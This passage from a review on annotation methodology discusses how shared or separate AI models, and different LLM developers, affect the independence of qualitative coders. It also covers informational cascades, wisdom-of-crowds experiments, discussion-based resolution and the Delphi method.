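Gao and colleagues made two other checks, but neither is good at detecting a lost idea. First, they compared each pair's codes with a master list and found no significant differences in coverage. They had built that list from codes that were common across the 32 codebooks, so a code that only one pair thought of would hardly count. Second, they found that the most frequent codes, including leadership, weakness and reasons to hire the candidate, were similar in every condition. These are standard subjects of job interviews, so almost anyone would code them. The equivalent in the hospital study would be to check that every pair had found "trust" and "distrust", when the worry is that no one will think of "trusts it but keeps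 a backup".

### The case for sharing

Speed is the most obvious argument for a shared model. Pairs who shared one live finished in 47 minutes on average, against 57 for pairs without AI, and nearly eight of the ten or eleven minutes they saved came from a shorter discussion. Neither the difference in total time nor the difference in discussion time was statistically significant. There would be more time to save on real projects. A doctoral student whom Gao and colleagues interviewed before building the tool said that a half-hour interview took an hour or two to code and another three hours to discuss.

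Gao and colleagues suspect that the time limit hid part of AI's benefit, because pairs without AI averaged 19 minutes in a 20-minute phase. But the four pairs who failed to finish on time all had AI, so the limit may instead have shortened the recorded times for pairs with AI.

A shared model also gives coders a common vocabulary. Gao and colleagues distinguish coders who express the same idea in different words from coders who have different ideas. If Ruth writes "doesn't rely on it" and Tom writes "backup habits", they may have had the same thought, and Ruth could adopt Tom's wording with little harm. One participant said a partner might write "intro" for "introduction", and considered the longer word more formal.

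A team could get most of this benefit by using AI after the first coding is complete. One researcher interviewed before the experiment, who distrusted any suggestion during open coding, wanted an AI to point out similar and different codes at that later stage. This would save the tedious work of matching synonyms without exposing Ruth to Tom's ideas while she was still reading.

The third argument for a shared model is that it shows coders their differences early. Gao and colleagues also saw the model as a compromise. Six of the eight researchers they had interviewed worried about being influenced by seeing colleagues' codes in shared documents, and a list of suggestions reveals those codes less directly.

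However, the coders in the experiment thought that the suggestions from their partner came from the AI, and learned otherwise only in the interview afterwards. A coder could therefore notice that a suggestion differed from her own code without knowing that her partner disagreed with her. Labelling such suggestions "from your partner" would make the disagreement visible, but Gao and colleagues point out that it might also change how much coders rely on them. Nobody has tested whether they would rely on them more or less.

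Coders liked the shared models. In each of the two shared conditions, five of the eight pairs described the work as smooth and quick, while only one person with a separate model thought it had made coding more efficient. Some beginners said the suggestions helped them get started. This is a good reason to use a shared model to train new coders, as long as the team doesn't count the practice labels as separate judgements.

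A shared model has to learn from somebody's labels, and a participant in *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2025), a study of how researchers would like to use AI in qualitative analysis, asked whose labels it should learn from if a team's agreement is already low. CoAIcoder trains its model on everyone's labels. If Tom and Ruth give the same remark different codes, it becomes an example of both. The coders don't necessarily contribute equally, though, because one who works twice as fast supplies twice as many examples.

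*Computational KJ-Ho* (2026), which proposes a method for analysing large amounts of qualitative data, describes the dilemma that researchers find it harder to reach consensus the more independent and diverse they are. Gao and colleagues recommend considering a shared model when time is short and the team can accept some communication between coders. For work that depends on creativity and individual perspective, as in much of psychology and anthropology, they suggest a separate model for each coder, trained on that coder's own history.

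The choice can also change during a project. It makes sense for coders to use separate models, or none, during open coding, because an idea lost then may never be recovered. Once they have agreed on a codebook, a shared model that has learned its rules does less harm, provided they turn it off for the items they will use to measure agreement.

### Separate models with a fixed codebook

Two older experiments compared shared and separate models for coders who chose from a fixed list of labels. Both suggest that separate models lower agreement, but neither isolated the effect of separate models as well as it first appears.

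Schulz and colleagues had experts mark reasoning steps in German texts, with suggestions from a shared model in three phases and from separate models in a later one. In the teaching texts, agreement between the assisted experts was 0.76 to 0.80 with the shared model and 0.72 with separate models. But the texts changed from phase to phase, and agreement between unassisted experts who read the same texts was also fairly low in the later phase. Agreement was higher among the assisted experts than the unassisted ones by 0.04 to 0.10 with the shared model and by 0.05 with separate models, so the gap hardly differed between the two setups.

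In the medical texts, the assisted experts' agreement fell much further, from between 0.60 and 0.73 with the shared model to 0.43 with separate models. Schulz and colleagues attribute the drop to the separate models pulling the experts in different directions. Their data fit this explanation, because the pull toward the model's labels described earlier was about as strong with separate models as with the shared one.

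Experts also accepted fewer suggestions from the separate models. Each had been trained on 250 texts, while the shared model had been trained on 550 or 650. Dividing the training data unavoidably makes the models worse, especially at the start of a project, when each coder has labelled very little. Schulz and colleagues preferred the shared model because they wanted a single standard set of labels, but a team that wants to use agreement as evidence has reason to be suspicious of the higher agreement.

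The second experiment is the study of German tweets by Beck and colleagues. Students who saw suggestions from one fixed model reached an agreement of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for students whose models also learned from their own labels. It would be natural to credit the separate models with preserving differences between the students, but the two groups already differed in the first round, when everyone had suggestions from the same model:

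| Agreement | Same fixed model throughout | Separate models in round 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Round 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Switching to separate models made no difference to the gap. One reason may be that at least 74% of each model's training data was common to all of them. Each model learned from the same 200 tweets labelled by experts and at most 70 labelled by its own student. A team that wants separate models for its coders should therefore check how much training data the models share.

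### Private chats with the same language model

CoAIcoder used a small classifier that had no codes of its own to offer, so keeping the coders' histories separate was almost enough to keep its suggestions to each coder independent. That technology is now out of date, and a current language model can suggest "distrust" before anyone on the team has coded an answer. If Ines, Tom and Ruth each open a private chat with the same model, they can't see one another's codes, but all three may get "distrust" as the first suggestion.

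In the earlier example, five coders who each adopted half of a shared model's suggestions counted as only 2.5 independent coders. If each has a private chat of the same accuracy instead, the error correlation between two coders is

r = 0.5 × 0.5 × (error correlation between their models' suggestions)

If the chats' errors have a correlation of 0.8, r is 0.2 and the five coders count as 2.8 independent coders. The correlation would have to fall to 0.4 for them to count as 3.6. Using models from different developers might lower it that far, but using private chats with one model may not.

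In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three coders refined codes proposed by an AI. All three initially accepted the AI's structure as helpful, then changed individual codes in their own ways. One drew on her experience as a tutor in a low- to middle-income country, and another changed codes to reflect his concern with fairness. When an AI code conflicted with a human one, they kept the human one. Each coder's perspective still influenced the details, but no group started without the AI's structure, so the study can't show which codes such a group would have found.

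No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a language model to repeat CoAIcoder's comparison between coders who share a model that learns from the whole team and coders who have separate models. The product-design experiment by Huang and colleagues varied only when teams could use the model. The closest recent comparison is a programming study, *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), in which ten pairs of computer science students worked together with one AI assistant that addressed them both, together with a personal assistant each, and alone with an assistant.

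The students relied less on AI-written code when they had a human partner, and least of all when the two shared an assistant. Some said they used the AI more responsibly because their partner could see what they did. This is almost the opposite of what happened with CoAIcoder, where second coders tended to lean on the suggestions. The likely reason is that the students watched each other use the assistant and discussed its answers, whereas the coders received each other's work without knowing it. If the result carries over to annotation, sharing an assistant openly could make people check its suggestions more carefully, but they would be making a joint judgement, which the team should count as one.

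Private assistants can also make teamwork harder. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), teams whose members worked in private AI sessions had trouble combining their results. One team received a Claude-drafted summary of hypotheses full of acronyms that other members couldn't understand. The paper suggests that private sessions may weaken a team's shared understanding, but presents this as a hypothesis because it didn't compare them with shared sessions. The equivalent in annotation would be three coders each producing a polished codebook, with nobody able to merge them.

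It is also unclear whether adapting an assistant to its user makes people's work more varied. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) randomly assigned 331 people a personalised, partly personalised or generic assistant for writing a marketing plan. The personalised assistant led to better plans, but the paper says personalisation could make people's work either more or less similar. An assistant adapted to Ines's past as a nurse might help her develop her own reading of the paper list, or it might just present the same "distrust" in words she finds more convincing.

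Making the suggestions themselves different may be more promising. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), people received plot ideas from AI personas deliberately designed to differ. Their ideas were no less varied than those of people without AI, and people who received a single plot produced more varied ideas. The study was small, and its authors call it a proof of concept. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a related design, comparing writers who have one general assistant with writers who have two specialised ones. But stories benefit from variety for its own sake. If a model told to be sceptical suggests "distrust" to Ines and a model told to be optimistic suggests "trust" to Tom, their disagreement may come from the instructions, and the team would learn nothing from it about the nurse.

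A team that gives each coder a private chat can check how separate the chats are by saving every suggestion and counting how often different coders received the same one for the same answer. On a sample with trusted labels, it can also count how often the chats made the same mistake. If Ines, Tom and Ruth all received "distrust" for the paper list, the team should treat their chats as one shared model for that answer.

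## Whether different models restore independence

Giving each coder a model from a different developer does not fully restore independence, because the models' mistakes are mostly related even though the companies build them separately. If Ines used Anthropic's Claude, Tom OpenAI's GPT and Ruth Google's Gemini, they would avoid relying on a single model, which tends to produce the same suggestion in each private chat, but the three models could still mislead them in similar ways.

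### Nine models and about two votes

The nine models that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes came from seven families, meaning groups of related models such as GPT or Llama. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from the most common human one.

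| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective number, ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

To predict what independent models would achieve, Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew each model's vote independently from that model's record and took the majority. The simulated models also did worse on items that divided people, so that difficulty can't explain most of the 22-point gap on MNLI. Even when all nine real models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1%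 of the time.

People appear about twice as independent as the models in these figures, but Kohli simulated the panels of people. For each item, a computer randomly drew ten labels from the pool of a hundred, as if ten strangers had answered. These simulated people make mistakes together only because some items are harder than others. If 95% of the pool chose the majority label for one item and 55% for another, most of the simulated errors would fall on the second. Two real coders who had trained together or used the same tool might share other mistakes too, but a random draw can't reproduce a link between particular people. The figures therefore describe strangers working separately, and a real team might well score lower. The simulated panels also had ten members, not nine. With nine, the same correlations would give about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

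The comparison also favours people because the correct answers come from the same hundred labels. If the models share a reading that only a minority of people hold, it counts as an error by every model. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, and some of them may have had a good reason. But the models counted as only 2.67 independent votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity isn't the main explanation.

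### How much the developer matters

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, provides the best evidence in favour of mixing developers. Seven models from seven developers checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as a laptop stand being silver. Each model used three prompts, which produced 21 sets of labels. The error correlation was 0.34 between different models and 0.53 between prompts on the same model, and the 21 sets were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

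Each family contributed only one model, so the 0.53 is the correlation between the same model's errors under different prompts. It therefore applies directly to coders who have private chats with the same model. It is lower than the 0.8 assumed in the earlier example of private chats, but changing the model helped more than rewording the prompt. Majority votes from three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

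The panel of all 21 sets was right 95.2% of the time and the best single set 92.1%, but this comparison probably overstates the panel's lead. The researchers had generated each description to fit an intended label, and they accepted that label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of the products. Their audit suggests that about 2% of the final labels are wrong, all in this unreviewed group. On those products, the scoring counts the panel's wrong answers as right and a model's right answers as wrong. If the best single set was right on half of them and agreed with the panel on the rest, the panel's true lead is about one percentage point instead of three.

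Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found almost no benefit from using models from different developers. They had models judge which of two chatbot responses was better. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. More capable models were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

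Among the capable models, pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Kohli found a similar pattern, with the highest correlation between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60, and a correlation of 0.44 between two OpenAI models.

Mixing strong models with weak ones increased independence. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of a strong model and a weak one correlated at only 0.07, and adding five weak models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the weak models were right on only 66% of the pairs, so a coder who followed one would gain independence and lose accuracy. The majority of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixture was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

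### The same wrong answer, or the same idea

Two models that are wrong about the same item may still give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would alert the team. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

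Measuring how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer would be useless for a codebook with only "trust" and "distrust", because they would always agree. It matters for a codebook with 20 codes, where a team might hope that different models would make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

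Open coding has no fixed list of wrong answers, and the worry is that different models will propose the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests from real users and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some wording also matched, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were asked to describe a range of phone cases and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

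Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will score as similar on this scale. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold the original study used for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

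The critics' data may be more useful to a team doing open coding. They asked each of 15 models from three developers 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. The models also produced 36 other comparisons, but a coder who asked once would usually get the river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made answers more varied. Asking one model for several different codes might therefore help open coding as much as switching to another developer's model, though neither approach has been tested on open coding.

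### Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Researchers know more about when models err together than about why. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they shared none of these traits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. These findings are associations, and to show a cause, researchers would have to change one ingredient, such as the training data, and keep the rest the same.

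Overlapping training data is the most natural explanation, but it is still a conjecture. Developers all train their models on large parts of the public internet. If most writing there treats praise for a product as a sign of trust, every model could learn to label the nurse's remark "trust". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) proposes this explanation but does not test it. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on text that other models wrote, but say the causes "remain unclear".

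Similar training methods may also explain why different models make similar mistakes. Developers usually refine their models using human ratings, and raters at different companies may reward the same kind of answer. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tried to produce the effect by giving three small models extra training on preferences, but the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the training lasted only 100 steps and used about 200 pairs.

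Some questions may also be hard for everyone, like the borderline X-rays. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own results, though, and Jo and colleagues show how this can hide a real problem. Suppose every model labels the nurse's remark "trust" because none of them understands why nurses keep paper lists. The calculation will classify the remark as hard and count the models' errors as independent, even though Ines would find the remark easy. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added models from other developers.

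Measuring difficulty from outside the group avoids this. Kohli used disagreement among people, which explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. Hossain and colleagues used the weak models' mistakes to measure difficulty for the strong ones, and the correlation among the strong models barely changed on their main dataset. Difficulty probably explains some shared errors, but these two results make it unlikely that it explains most. A team that only wants to know how many independent votes it has can ignore the cause, because shared errors reduce that number whatever causes them.

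### From models that vote to coders who take advice

All these studies measured models answering without human coders. Coders may reject a model's suggestion or never read it, so the correlation between two models' answers can differ from the correlation between the labels chosen by the people using them.

Suppose Ines and Tom work like the five coders in the earlier example, with the same 70% accuracy and the same habit of adopting half the suggestions, but each has a different model. The models are also right 70% of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.34, as in *SynthAVE*. Both models are then wrong on 0.3² + 0.34 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 16.1% of the answers. Ines and Tom both follow their models on a quarter of the answers and err independently on the rest, where both are wrong 9% of the time. Overall, the share of answers that both get wrong is

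0.25 × 0.161 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 10.8%

With one shared model, the 16.1% becomes 30% and the total is 14.3%.

| | No suggestions | Two different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation between the coders | 0 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of coders | 2 | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Agreement | 58% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Answers both get wrong, per 1,000 | 90 | 108 | 143 |
| Odds that an agreed label is right | 5.4 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |

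Using two models removes about two thirds of the extra shared mistakes. Five coders who each used a different such model would count as 3.7 independent coders, compared with 2.5 if they shared one. If the models' errors correlated at 0.56, like those of GPT, Claude and Grok, the five coders would count as 3.2. So different models help even when their errors are quite strongly correlated, as long as coders often ignore the suggestions.

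Using different models to gain independence can reduce accuracy, because only one coder can have the best model unless several are equally good. Single sets of labels in *SynthAVE* ranged from 76% to 92% correct. A coder who adopts half the suggestions would be right 81% of the time with the most accurate set and 73% with the least accurate.

The example also assumes that Ines is equally likely to adopt any suggestion. But a mistake that several models make may be a plausible one that people would also miss. Her model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 answers, and Tom's model makes 161 of the same mistakes. If she caught 80% of the mistakes that only her model made but 20% of the shared ones, 82% of the mistakes she missed would be ones that Tom's model had also suggested to him. Checking would have made her labels more accurate, but most of the remaining errors would be the kind that a second coder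 is least likely to expose.

Spiro comes closest to testing whether models' shared errors reach people. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and their errors correlated at 0.77. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so even two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the others in this section.

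Spiro then checked whether human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch had moved towards the models'. They had, but movement towards the truth explained nearly all of the shift, and the rest was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to follow the models, which were much less accurate than they were, and the community-wide forecasts don't show who had consulted a model.

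An annotation experiment could test more directly whether using different models restores independence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, everyone in a group saw suggestions from the same model. Adding a group whose five coders each saw a different model's suggestions would show how often a majority still chose the wrong label.

Until someone runs that experiment, a team can choose its models by their errors instead of their brands. It can test several models on answers with trusted labels, discard the inaccurate models, and pick those whose mistakes overlap least. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so the sample needn't be large.

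## When coders should see one another's labels

Colleagues can influence a coder in the same way a model can. If Ruth can see that Tom labelled the nurse's remark "trust", she has his answer before she has worked out her own. But a colleague may have noticed something a coder missed, so most teams want coders to compare labels eventually. The team therefore has to decide when coders can see one another's labels.

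Coders' independence depends on what each coder can see before she commits to a label, more than on whether they work at the same time (synchronously) or at different times (asynchronously). Five coders who label the same interviews in the same hour, each in a private file, judge separately. If they label them on different days in one shared spreadsheet, the last coder can read four answers before giving her own.

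| Schedule | What a coder can see before committing | Separate judgements the team ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Separate work with no contact | The item and the codebook | One from every coder |
| Work in turn, with earlier labels visible | Every earlier coder's label | The first coder's |
| Live work in a shared document | Whatever colleagues have entered so far | Often just one per passage, from whoever reached it first |
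| Separate first pass, then discussion | The item and the codebook | One from every coder, plus a joint label |

Live work is the hardest to interpret afterwards, because how much each coder saw depends on who worked faster. Some popular software works this way. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CollabCoder*, criticise Atlas.ti Web, a program for qualitative analysis, for keeping everyone's codes visible to the whole team throughout. (When coders saw each other's codes only through a shared model, as in CoAIcoder, working live and working in turn gave no significantly different results.)

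### How a mistake spreads when coders work in turn

People who see one another's choices can all settle on the same wrong answer even if none of them wants to conform. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen among people who reason correctly.

Suppose Tom, Ruth and Ines label the nurse's remark in that order. Each reads such remarks correctly 70% of the time, "trust" and "distrust" are equally common, and each coder sees the earlier labels but not the reasons for them. Suppose also that a coder tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. Tom reads the remark as "trust" and labels it that way. If Ruth reads it the same way, she writes "trust" too. If she reads it as "distrust", her reading and Tom's cancel out, so she tosses a coin. She follows Tom's "trust" with probability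 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if Tom is right and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if he is wrong.

Ines now sees two labels of "trust", but she reads the remark as "distrust". The odds on "trust" are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) × (0.3/0.7) = 1.3

"Trust" is still more likely to be right, so Ines should write it and ignore her own reading. A fourth coder can work out that Ines would have written "trust" whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her label. He is in the same position she was and also writes "trust", as does everyone after him. This is an informational cascade, in which people's choices no longer depend on their own information.

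Cascades start quickly. With 70% accurate coders, the first two labels match on 79% of answers, and from then on everybody copies them. Here is how five such coders compare with five who work separately:

| | Separately | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a coder | 70% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 83.7% | 75.1% |
| Answers with a unanimous vote | 17% | 79% |
| Odds that a unanimous label is right | 69 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

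Individual coders become slightly more accurate because later ones can use the earlier labels, but the majority label becomes less accurate because it reflects fewer separate readings. Adding coders hardly helps, since by Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula even an infinite sequence of coders would settle on the wrong label for about 25% of answers.

Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, found in a laboratory that when people voted in turn and could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, their own votes became more accurate, but the majority was wrong more often. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) reports that groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each. Frey and van de Rijt's appendix compares voting in turn with voting separately on 25 of the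 questions. Separate voting produced more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie. In the session of March 6, 2017, the majority was correct on 24 questions when people voted separately and on 17 when they voted in turn.

In a second experiment, held online, up to 100 people answered each question in turn. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. This couldn't happen in the strict model, so people evidently still paid some attention to their own knowledge. On difficult questions, a majority that was wrong stayed wrong. Coders might therefore correct Tom if he misread a plain statement, but they are less likely to correct him about the paper list.

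Teams that have to label in turn can reduce the damage by sharing more than labels. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a cascade can reverse if people see the private information behind earlier choices. Ines might label an item "trust" but add the note "my own reading was distrust, because of the paper list". If the next two coders also note that they read the item as "distrust", there is soon little evidence left for "trust", even though every label so far is "trust".

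The order of the coders matters too. Suppose Ines, the former nurse, reads such remarks correctly 90% of the time. If she goes first, Tom and Ruth should both copy her, so all three labels reflect only her judgement. If she goes third, her reading outweighs the two labels before it and she can break the cascade, but she sees those labels before she records her own. A separate first pass avoids both drawbacks.

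### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In many experiments, people answer alone, then see other people's answers and can revise their own. Two of the best known appear to support opposite conclusions about whether this helps.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

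Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the group's range, so it would have been a mistake to treat the narrow range as a sign of accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people, most of them in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, then revised their estimates twice after seeing the average answer of their connections. Everyone in the decentralised networks had four connections, while in the centralised ones one person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer.

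In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the error of the group's average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and did so in 12 of the 13 trials. Control groups that revised without seeing anyone's answers hardly improved.

Becker (2018), in a dissertation on the same subject, explains the conflict by arguing that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. This is more convincing than an explanation based on the shape of the networks, because the Zurich groups were decentralised too. Everybody saw the same average or the same twelve estimates, and nobody had a special position.

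The results also conflict less than their titles suggest. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise to 100 and 120. Their average is still 110, so the pair's joint answer is no more accurate, but the mean squared error of their individual guesses has fallen from 1,000 to 200. If the variance of the guesses falls and the error of their average doesn't change, the mean squared individual error must fall. Becker points out that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual errors did fall. Lorenz and colleagues were right that convergence is poor evidence of a better group answer, but it had made the individual students more accurate.

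Whether the group improves depends partly on who revises their estimates. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise less, even after allowing for how far their estimates were from their neighbours', so the group drifted towards its better-informed members. Improvement also depends on where the average lies relative to the truth. When Zurich students estimated the population density of Switzerland, their typical first answer was 132 people per square kilometre and the truth was 184, but a few huge guesses pulled the arithmetic mean up to 2,644. Showing students such averages pushed their estimates upwards, which happened to be the right direction.

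In the centralised networks, the outcome depended on the central person's estimate. The error of the group's average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. An annotation team has the same structure if everyone reads the senior researcher's labels or sees suggestions from one model.

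Whether decentralised exchange works better can depend on the group's first estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first estimates were wildly high, groups did better with more centralised influence, because a randomly chosen central person was unlikely to have made one of those estimates. Decentralised influence worked better when the first estimates were closer to a bell curve.

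### Why labels are different from estimates

In most coding, a coder can't move halfway from "trust" to "distrust", whereas someone guessing the number of candies in a jar can adjust their guess by any amount. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), by Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, argues that this changes the effect of seeing other people's answers. When people choose between two options, exchanging answers is most likely to enlarge the majority, even when the majority is wrong. The encouraging results from decentralised networks therefore apply better to rating scales, such as how much a nurse trusts the software from 0 to 100, than to a list of codes.

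Suppose five coders, each 70% accurate, vote separately and then see the count. If everyone in the minority switches, the majority label stays the same and is still right on 83.7% of answers. But every vote is now unanimous, and the odds that a unanimous label is right are only about 5 to 1. Before the switch, the odds were 69 to 1 for a 5–0 vote, 13 to 1 for a 4–1 vote and 2.3 to 1 for a 3–2 vote. The team can still tell these votes apart if it kept the first-pass labels.

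Revision can also improve labels. Frey and van de Rijt cite experiments in which groups did better after members saw other people's independent votes and revised their own. This fits with the warning about majorities, since enlarging a majority helps when most people start out right. In both cases, the count means little unless people cast their first votes separately.

### Discussing the disagreements

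Tom can learn from a discussion that he missed the sentence about the paper list, which is a much better reason to change his label than learning from a vote count that he is in the minority.

The evidence that talking beats exchanging answers is mixed. Becker's dissertation describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion made groups' estimates more accurate and written feedback did not. But the groups did the task several times and the people working alone did it only once, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, small groups that debated produced better estimates than large groups whose members answered separately, and participants' reports suggested that giving arguments was an important reason for the improvement. That study didn't compare debate with written exchange. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*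 (2020) argues that neither format is better in general and that earlier researchers got contradictory results because they expected one to be.

Some disagreements also remain after a good discussion. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues had crowdworkers discuss texts they had classified differently, in one objective task and one subjective task. Discussion made answers more accurate but didn't settle every case. Whether a case was settled depended on how divided the workers were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they argued.

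Discussion, like asking coders for their reasons, can help a team tell mistakes from differences of perspective, as long as coders don't have to agree by the end. The team should record any item they still disagree about as disputed. If every discussion has to end in consensus, the team can't tell from the final labels whether a coder corrected a mistake or gave up a different interpretation.

Coders can resolve disagreements without meeting. In a 2019 study of diabetic eye disease, Schaekermann and colleagues had five panels of three retina specialists grade 499 photographs. One panel settled its disagreements in person. The other four used an online tool in which the specialists took turns reviewing each disputed image in their own time until they agreed. The remote panels' final grades closely matched the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Two of the remote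 panels also used a rubric covering specific features of the image, and they needed fewer rounds to agree.

The high kappas show that a panel's decisions are repeatable and are a good argument for remote discussion. They aren't evidence that the specialists in a panel agreed independently, because each panel reached a single grade through discussion. The panels also reviewed only disputed images, so they couldn't catch a mistake that all three members had made at the start.

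### The Delphi method

In a meeting, a coder's influence may depend on seniority or on how much she talks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers, repeating the process for several rounds. Almaatouq and colleagues treat influence as fairly decentralised in Delphi and more centralised in open discussion, because some people dominate the discussion.

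For the nurse's remark, each coder would submit a label and a one-sentence reason. The facilitator would share the reasons without names, and the coders would label the remark again. Ruth would have to respond to the argument about the paper list without knowing whether the project's director or its newest assistant had made it.

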